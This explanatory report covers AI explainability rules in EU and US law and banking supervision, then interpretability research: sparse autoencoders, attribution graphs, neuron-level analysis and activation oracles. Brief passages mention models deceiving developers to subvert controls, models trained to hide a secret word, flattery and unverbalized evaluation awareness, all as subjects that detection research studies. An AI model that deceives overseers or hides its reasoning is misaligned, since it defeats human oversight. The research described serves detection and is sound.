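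Article 86 is wider than the GDPR's rule in one respect. The GDPR's rule concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a loan officer makes on the basis of a model's score. But Article 86 may require less explanation, because the bank can truthfully describe the model's role ("the officer refused every application with a score below 600") without knowing how the model produced the score. The courts will have to decide how much more the "main elements" include. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

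### Documents and human oversight

The AI Act's requirements for the design of high-risk systems mostly concern what the provider tells the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). These systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

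*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to supervise the system, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A provider can't be blamed for not using a method that doesn't exist yet, but its duty presumably grows as methods improve.

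A provider can meet much of this for a language model with a narrow task. If the model sorts job applications, the provider can measure its accuracy on different groups of applicants, describe the documents it handles badly and give recruiters a way to overrule it. But the documentation can't list failures that nobody has thought of, and a recruiter who sees only a convincing summary may have no reason to overrule the model.

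These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I have until 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The act will cover systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements.

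Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the legislators did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the act became generally applicable. But the right depends on whether a system is high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then. A refused borrower can rely more confidently on the GDPR.

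In the United States, NIST's voluntary framework recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models and interpret outputs in context, but it prescribes no method. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Developers can comply using behavioural tests alone. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, which might be hard to establish without looking inside the model, though the law does not require this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and an Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028.

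### American bank supervisors leave out generative AI

Banks have had rules about models for longer than most organisations. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, under which banks were expected to document their models, have independent staff validate them and understand their limits. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law.

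The new guidance still expects validators to check whether a model is conceptually sound. For some models, they can examine the underlying theory. For others, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical, so a bank may choose to compare the model's results with another model's instead of using interpretability measures.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves how to control them. A bank has more federal guidance on a simple statistical model of loan defaults than on a language model that advises its customers. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones, which suggests that they see the gap as temporary.

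The agencies also rescinded the Comptroller's Handbook booklet on model risk, an older text that dealt with explainability more directly (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet as a useful precedent because it set an expectation that a bank with a hard-to-evaluate model would determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use.

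### Why the rules for bank models strain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote before that change, so their account of American guidance is out of date, but the difficulties they describe also arise elsewhere. They reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Most never mention explainability, but it is implicit throughout. Directors must understand a model well enough to challenge it. Its documentation must set out its theory, assumptions and logic. Independent validators must judge whether it is sound, and staff who use it must be able to question results that make no sense.

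A linear regression can meet all of these demands because anyone can read how much each input adds to the result, which nobody can do for a model with billions of interacting parameters. The paper warns that complex models may fail to meet the guidelines, especially if supervisors interpret them strictly.

Risk ratings make this problem worse because the guidelines tell banks to supervise riskier models more closely, and complexity raises a model's rating. Banks must therefore explain complex models more thoroughly, although these models are harder to explain.

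A model can also be hard to explain because another company built it. Most banks cannot afford to train a large language model, so they buy access to one, and its developer may refuse to describe the training data or allow an independent examination. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, half of the financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used, because they relied on outside models. Regulators differ on how well a firm must understand such a model. The Emirati central bank considers a model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it, a standard that would seem to exclude every commercial language model. Japan's regulator lets the firm validate a supplier's model using the best information available.

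It is also unclear what counts as a change to a model. A bank normally has to review a model again after changing it, but an AI model may update automatically as new data arrive. For many uses of generative AI, validators have no agreed right answers to compare the outputs with.

Explanation tools help only partly when a model cannot be explained. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an explanation from a tool such as SHAP may not match what the model did, may change drastically after a tiny change in the input, and may look plausible but mislead. There is no accepted way to measure whether such an explanation is correct.

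Some banks are now trying newer methods that examine a model's internals. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), written by two Barclays employees, applies mechanistic interpretability to language models in finance and presents it as a way to identify and locate changes in a model's computation. The approach could help with model updates. Suppose a bank uses a language model to label company news as good or bad for a share price. Its validators could find the features that drive the label, suppress them to confirm that the label changes, and repeat the experiment after each update. If different features drove the label after an update, they would know to validate the model again, even if its accuracy on old news had not changed. But they would need access to the model's activations, which suppliers of closed models don't normally give their customers.

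### Safeguards in place of an explanation

The BIS paper's most important proposal is to let banks use some models they can't fully explain. (The paper gives its authors' views, not necessarily those of the BIS.) A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing them in quite different scenarios. Supervisors could then waive part of the explainability standard if the complex model were "unambiguously and significantly better", its explainability gap were limited and the intended use posed an acceptable risk.

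The waiver would come with conditions. The bank, and perhaps an outside party, would frequently test whether the model gives stable and repeatable results. Staff would monitor its outputs and keep tighter control of its data. An automatic circuit breaker would stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appeared. The paper also summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which an insurer could limit a complex model to challenging or fine-tuning a traditional one.

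Models that set a bank's own capital requirement call for more caution, because the bank gains when such a model underestimates risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement below the result of the regulators' standard formula.

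A bank with €800 million of assets, weighted for risk by the standard formula, would need €64 million of capital at the basic minimum of 8%. If the bank's own model produced a figure of only €400 million, the requirement would halve to €32 million. The international Basel III rules limit this reduction with a floor, which is 72.5% of the standard figure once fully phased in. The bank would therefore have to use at least €580 million, and would need €46.4 million of capital. The paper gives no figure for a stricter floor, but at 90% the bank would need €57.6 million. If the model then turned out to be badly wrong and the standard formula right, the bank would be €6.4 million short, compared with €32 million if there were no floor.

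This safeguard works even if nobody understands the model, because the harm is a sum of money and the model can be compared with a standard formula. Most other uses of models have neither feature. For example, no floor limits the harm when a model wrongly refuses someone a mortgage or gives a customer bad advice about a pension.

The general waiver is weak for a different reason, because it depends on performance. The neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia would have been a good candidate, since it clearly outperformed logistic regression. Its results would probably have been stable too, because a model that has learned a dangerous rule can apply it consistently. Monitoring would have caught the fault too late. A waiver is easier to defend where errors show up quickly and the organisation can reverse them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves expect that the lack of explainability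 may confine language models to low-risk activities.

### Accurate predictions and hidden causes

Even a model that predicts perfectly may not support the conclusion an organisation draws from it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of an employer whose model predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. The employer treats a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The model may be right about who leaves, but the records the employer tested it on contain nothing about diligence.

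Suppose the employer has records of 100 past employees. Two accounts of why people leave could look like this:

| | Left within a year | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the records | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, lacking diligence (first account) | 36 | 6 |
| Of these, lacking diligence (second account) | 4 | 6 |

On the first account, nearly everyone who left lacked diligence. On the second, 10% of those who left and 10% of those who stayed lacked it, so diligence had nothing to do with leaving, and the cause might have been bad shifts. The records show only who left, so both accounts fit them exactly, and ten thousand more records of the same kind would not help the employer choose between them.

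The paper puts this in general form. Let o stand for everything observed and z for the hidden trait or cause. Any account of how they are related can be written as

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where p(o) is how often each observation occurs and q(z | o) is the probability of the hidden trait given that observation. For any observation, the values of q add up to 1 across all the possible traits, so adding up the right-hand side always gives back p(o), whichever q the employer believes. The observations therefore can't favour one q over another. Something else has to rule out the alternatives, such as a direct measurement of diligence, a suitable experiment or an assumption that the employer can defend.

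The mathematics is simple, but it assumes no knowledge of how z and o are related, and in practice people often know something. Mukundan and colleagues accept this. They give the detection of diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs as a case where the inference is sound, because the disease produces visible signs that doctors understand. They argue that the organisation must state and justify such knowledge, and can't substitute an accuracy score for it.

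The argument also implies a limit to what interpretability can contribute. Researchers can observe and alter a model's activations, so its computation is not hidden the way an applicant's character is, although more than one account of that computation may fit their experiments. They might prove that a gap in employment lowered an applicant's score, which would satisfy a law that requires disclosure of the principles actually applied. But this would not show that gaps in employment indicate a lack of diligence, or that the employer was right to reject the applicant.

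Some existing rules touch on this second question. Article 10 of the AI Act, which the EU has postponed along with Articles 13 and 14, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their assumptions about what their data measure. NIST's framework, which is voluntary, recommends checking whether a system measures what it claims to. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to go further and require a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim. The organisation would state exactly what it infers about people, give the evidence, and say for which people and settings the evidence holds. If the evidence fell short, the organisation would have to find better evidence or narrow or withdraw the claim, and reconsider past decisions. The organisation would bear the burden of proof, so a rejected applicant would not have to prove that they are diligent. Mukundan and colleagues derive this duty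 from the Supreme Court of India's 2017 judgment recognising a right to privacy, but courts have yet to test this extension of the ruling.

An organisation could often comply by claiming less. A lender could say only that applicants like this one miss payments more often, which is a forecast it can check against repayment records. The employer could say that it rejects people who are likely to leave within a year, instead of using the word "diligence". It would then have to defend that policy openly, including to applicants whose predecessors left because of the shifts.

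## How can a model's computation be broken into parts that people can read?

To explain a model, researchers need parts that a person can describe and that together account for what the model does. Neurons, the individual units inside a language model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), seem like the obvious choice. Each neuron combines its inputs into one number, which is how strongly it fires. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that strength and adds the result to the residual stream.

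Many neurons seem to fire on unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a bank saw this second neuron fire while its model assessed a loan, it would learn almost nothing about how the model reached its output.

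For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which each concept has its own direction across many neurons. With n neurons, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles, so the neurons can represent more than n concepts.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). To read off a concept, the model multiplies the activation by that concept's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others, so the model can get the right answer by ignoring negative readings. When the first two concepts are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The answer is still right, but both signals are half as strong. Superposition therefore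 works well only if few concepts are present at once.

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes three other ways they could arise, and Bricken and colleagues give a further one. In their example, a model has one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and there are four equally common situations that each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires in two situations, even without superposition.

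### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts lie in superposition, researchers have to find the directions that represent them. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, which they trained on 8 billion activations from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their main analysis used an autoencoder with 4,096 features.

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns an activation x into a strength for every feature:

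f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Training sets the numbers in W, b and c. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, which switches that feature off. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction d of length 1 and adds the directions up in proportion to the strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training then adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

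Minimising the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate. The other term, the sparsity rule, adds the total feature strength multiplied by λ, a number that the researchers choose. Without this second term, an autoencoder with 4,096 features could rebuild 512 numbers perfectly in countless ways, for example by using one feature to copy each neuron, and researchers would learn nothing new.

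Suppose the activation is (4.1, 3.9, 2.1, 1.9), b is zero, and the autoencoder has six features.

| Feature | Encoder's result | Strength after ReLU | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 6 | 6 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| French | 2 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Recipes | −1 | 0 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Three others | Below zero | 0 | Not needed here |

The legal feature contributes 6 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (3, 3, 3, 3), and the French feature contributes 2 × (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) = (1, 1, −1, −1). The rebuilt activation is their sum, (4, 4, 2, 2). Each of the four numbers depends on both features, so no single number is enough to identify the input as a legal text in French.

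The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in every place, so the squared error is 0.04. If λ is 0.5, the sparsity term is 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the loss is 4.04. Switching on the recipe feature at a strength of 0.2 would remove the error, but the loss would rise to 0.5 × 8.2 = 4.1. The autoencoder therefore leaves the feature off, and a small error remains. A higher λ gives shorter descriptions with larger errors.

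As a side effect, the rule makes the autoencoder produce feature values that are too low. For example, cutting the legal feature from 6 to 5.75 would add about 0.06 to the squared error but take 0.125 off the sparsity term.

The words "legal text" come from people, since training produces only numbers. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect passages that activate the feature, including some that activate it only weakly. They also look at which next words the feature makes more likely. A person or another language model then proposes a label.

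These labels can be wrong even when they fit every example. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature had seemed to stand for any sum ending in 5, because the text that followed in the examples did end in 5. The full set of sums showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This check isn't possible for a feature that seems to stand for refusing a harmful request, because nobody can list every possible input.

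Researchers also choose the number of features, which affects what each feature means. With more features, a broad one tends to split into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A narrow feature can also stop a broad one from activating on some of the cases it should cover. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate for New York or Los Angeles, so somebody monitoring it would miss those two cities without knowing it.

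### From features to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation, but a description of what is present at one point doesn't show how the model computed it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

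ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) holds the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) converts them into a contribution at layer ℓ. Training again balances squared error against a sparsity penalty. This penalty levels off for strong features, so it puts less pressure on the transcoder to understate them.

The researchers could then replace all the model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and run the result, which they call a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original model predicted the right word with less than 80% confidence, because easy words would have raised the score without showing much.

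To study a single prompt, the researchers closed this gap by adding the transcoder's errors back as error nodes. They also fixed the attention patterns, and the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

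When the attention patterns are held fixed, a feature's influence on a later feature is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a feature for "Digital" has strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a later feature, while another feature has strength 3 and a connection of weight −0.2 to the same later feature. Their influences are 2 and −0.6, which add up to 1.4. If the attention patterns could change, doubling the "Digital" feature's strength might also change which words the model drew information from, and no single number would describe its influence.

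Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the influences and scale them so that those arriving at each node add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate node, A³ through two, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

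Researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the model's output. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. The default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70. With 27 nodes, the score was 0.58. A graph small enough to take in at a glance therefore leaves out a good deal of the computation.

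### How a model completes an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organisation doesn't exist, so the model could not have memorised the answer.

The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for saying its first letter in the right position. These feed into features for saying "DA" followed by something, and for saying "DAG". Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N has already been written.

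The researchers simplified the graph by hand to get this account. For example, three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. Only the initial D mattered here, so the researchers merged the three features into one box.

The researchers then tested the account in the original model by reversing the sign of each group of features. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, as the graph predicted. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features. These experiments also held the attention patterns fixed, so they could not reveal any effect that depends on attention.

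The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by steering attention, which the method leaves out. This gap is small for an acronym, but in other cases it leaves the main step unexplained. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It showed that the model copied the letter of the correct option, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

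A cross-layer transcoder can also oversimplify a computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. That made the graph much easier to read, but the original model may actually have strengthened the signal layer by layer.

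### The case for going back to neurons

These methods would be less necessary if people could read the neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly, because they used the output of an MLP, which mixes its neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves.

They tested this on grammar, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked neurons by their influence on that preference, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average values. They scored the result as

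faithfulness = (C − E) ÷ (M − E)

where M is the margin by which the full model prefers the right verb, C is the margin with only the chosen neurons working normally, and E is the margin with every neuron at its average. If M is 4, E is 0 and C is 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they set only the chosen neurons to their averages and checked that the preference disappeared.

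The necessary circuits were about 100 times smaller when the researchers measured the neurons before the MLP mixed them. Sparse autoencoder features still did somewhat better, but neurons matched them once the researchers used a more accurate way of estimating influence. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment on a Llama model. They found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

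Ameisen and colleagues had instead found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on all their measures. But they had selected neurons by firing strength, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by their effect on the answer. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task, and success on it is little evidence of how many neurons a model needs to draft a contract.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, made the argument famous. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped build the case he now rejects. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and this became the standard picture of superposition. Cammarata points out that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing the car there. He also says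 that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right shape.

He then retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was interpretable, but by his estimate 99–100% were in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. In smaller networks, a neuron represented a broader concept, such as cars in general, rather than a mixture of unrelated ones.

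Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron picks up new patterns during training that are related to ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its responses make sense given how they developed. It is less clear that this could explain Bricken and colleagues' neuron, which responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean, although it came from a tiny model with only 512 neurons.

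His estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, in which he counts each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what the auditor treats as one thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats.

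### Testing the descriptions

In November, Cammarata's colleagues provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons to zero on every token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

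They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each one. A separate model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted values that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also used descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token body of text.

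The last result is impressive because a vague description would give little help in beating so many real examples. The 95% is easier to misread. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 in which the neuron fires strongly, but would also wrongly pick out about 50,000 others. The description would help explain what the neuron does, but it would be a poor way to detect when the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

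*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John", a connection missing from an automated description of when it fires.

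Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

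The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons are therefore useful to a team that has no labelled examples, because using them requires no further training.

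### What the critics dispute

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), objects that Goodfire's 92.2% comes from one model and leaves out that model's shared expert, a part of each MLP that runs on every token. Counting the shared expert, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. The model is still sparse, though less so than the 92.2% figure suggests.

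The reply then applies the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the three other families that don't use a mixture of experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. These results don't show that individual neurons are unreadable, and inneratom-ai has not yet published its test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

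Other critics question the researchers' choice of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, since those are the ones that worry people. It calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

Independent tests would also be welcome because Goodfire has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying the company or working with it.

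The two sides may each be partly right, about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A toy model that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons is probably not a counterexample. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. If Linsefors is right, people could read the neurons directly but would still need something like a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream.

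*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also gives evidence against using neurons as the parts. It reports that explanations based on the neurons of AlexNet, an older image model, are less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the directions in which the model's activations vary most. This is a reason not to assume that every network has readable neurons, although Cammarata could reply that older architectures are messier.

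In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also found two directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He set out to find such directions, so they may be rare in normal operation. But they raise a problem for labelling sparse autoencoder features and neurons. Both add a fixed direction at varying strength, and a label such as "French" assumes that the direction means the same thing at every strength.

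### What complete coverage would require

For an organisation that wants to account for everything in a model, the main advantage of neurons is that they form a fixed list. Together they also reproduce the MLPs exactly. An auditor could report that 90% of them have a tested description and name the ones that don't. With a sparse autoencoder, nobody knows how many concepts the dictionary has missed, and a larger dictionary produces a different set of features.

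The biggest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.6 million poles. If 2–4% of the poles were unexplained, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen, the auditor would still have between 52,000 and 104,000 left to explain, and some of those could be important.

Descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly, so weak activations are another gap. Dropping them raises loss by an average of 2.9%, which suggests that they hardly matter, but the rise could be concentrated in a few tokens. If dropping them made no difference on 99% of tokens, the loss on the remaining 1% could be almost four times its normal level, and a safety team would want to know which tokens those were.

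A complete list of neurons would also leave out attention, so it could not by itself explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 1945. Nor would it show how the neurons work together. Even if every label were correct, no person could follow 286,000 neurons on one token, so someone would still have to choose which to leave out, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune a graph.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to avoid the problem by training models that are easier to read from the start. They force most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks often contain neurons that match natural concepts, with a small number of connections that people can interpret. For a model of a given size, more zeros mean less capability, but making the model larger improves the trade-off.

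## How can a model's internal state be put into words?

Researchers can turn a whole activation into an answer, a list of words or a paragraph, instead of labelling a model's neurons or features. The methods differ mainly in how much a researcher must already suspect about what the activation represents.

### Asking a question about an activation

Researchers use a linear probe to answer one fixed question, such as whether a text is in French. They collect the model's activations on labelled French and non-French texts and look for a direction that separates the two groups. One simple method is to subtract the average non-French activation from the average French one. To score a new activation, they multiply it by this direction, number by number, and add up the results.

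Suppose a French contract has the activation (4, 4, 2, 2), an English contract (3, 3, 3, 3), a French chat (1, 1, −1, −1) and an English chat (0, 0, 0, 0). The direction (1, 1, −1, −1) gives both French texts a score of 4 and both English texts a score of 0, so it is a perfect probe for French in this example. But if all the French examples were contracts and all the English ones were chats, subtracting the English average from the French average would give the direction (4, 4, 2, 2). That probe gives the English contract a score of 36 and the French chat only 4, so it mostly detects contracts.

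Better examples would fix this, but even a good probe shows only that an activation contains the information. The model may not use it, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

An activation oracle is more flexible because it takes questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

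h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

This scaling gives the added activation the same length as the oracle's own. The oracle trained on about a million examples in which it had to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text (for example, whether a review was positive), or predict the words just before or after the activations.

To test whether an oracle can find something that isn't in the text, the researchers used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The researchers wrote two versions of the question by hand and reported results for the one that worked better. They also warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and usually gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

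Repeating the question can filter out some of the guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle about each secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Without the filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. With it, the oracle answered in only 19.4% of cases but was right in 94.3% of those. Out of 1,000 cases, that would be about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534. The filter can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes consistently.

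The wording of the question also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their scores by 10%. For instance, they could ask why the assistant had given an answer, or whether it had done so out of ethical concern. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles answered "No" to almost everything. On a test for flattery, one such oracle was right only half the time, but its AUC was 0.83, because it generally gave "Yes" a higher probability for flattering answers, though not high enough to output "Yes". The order of the options can also affect the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapping the two options and averaging the results.

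An oracle can also give a correct answer that a researcher could have got by reading the text the model was processing. Much of the oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, so it may work out roughly what the text said and answer from that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this shortcut, which it calls text inversion.

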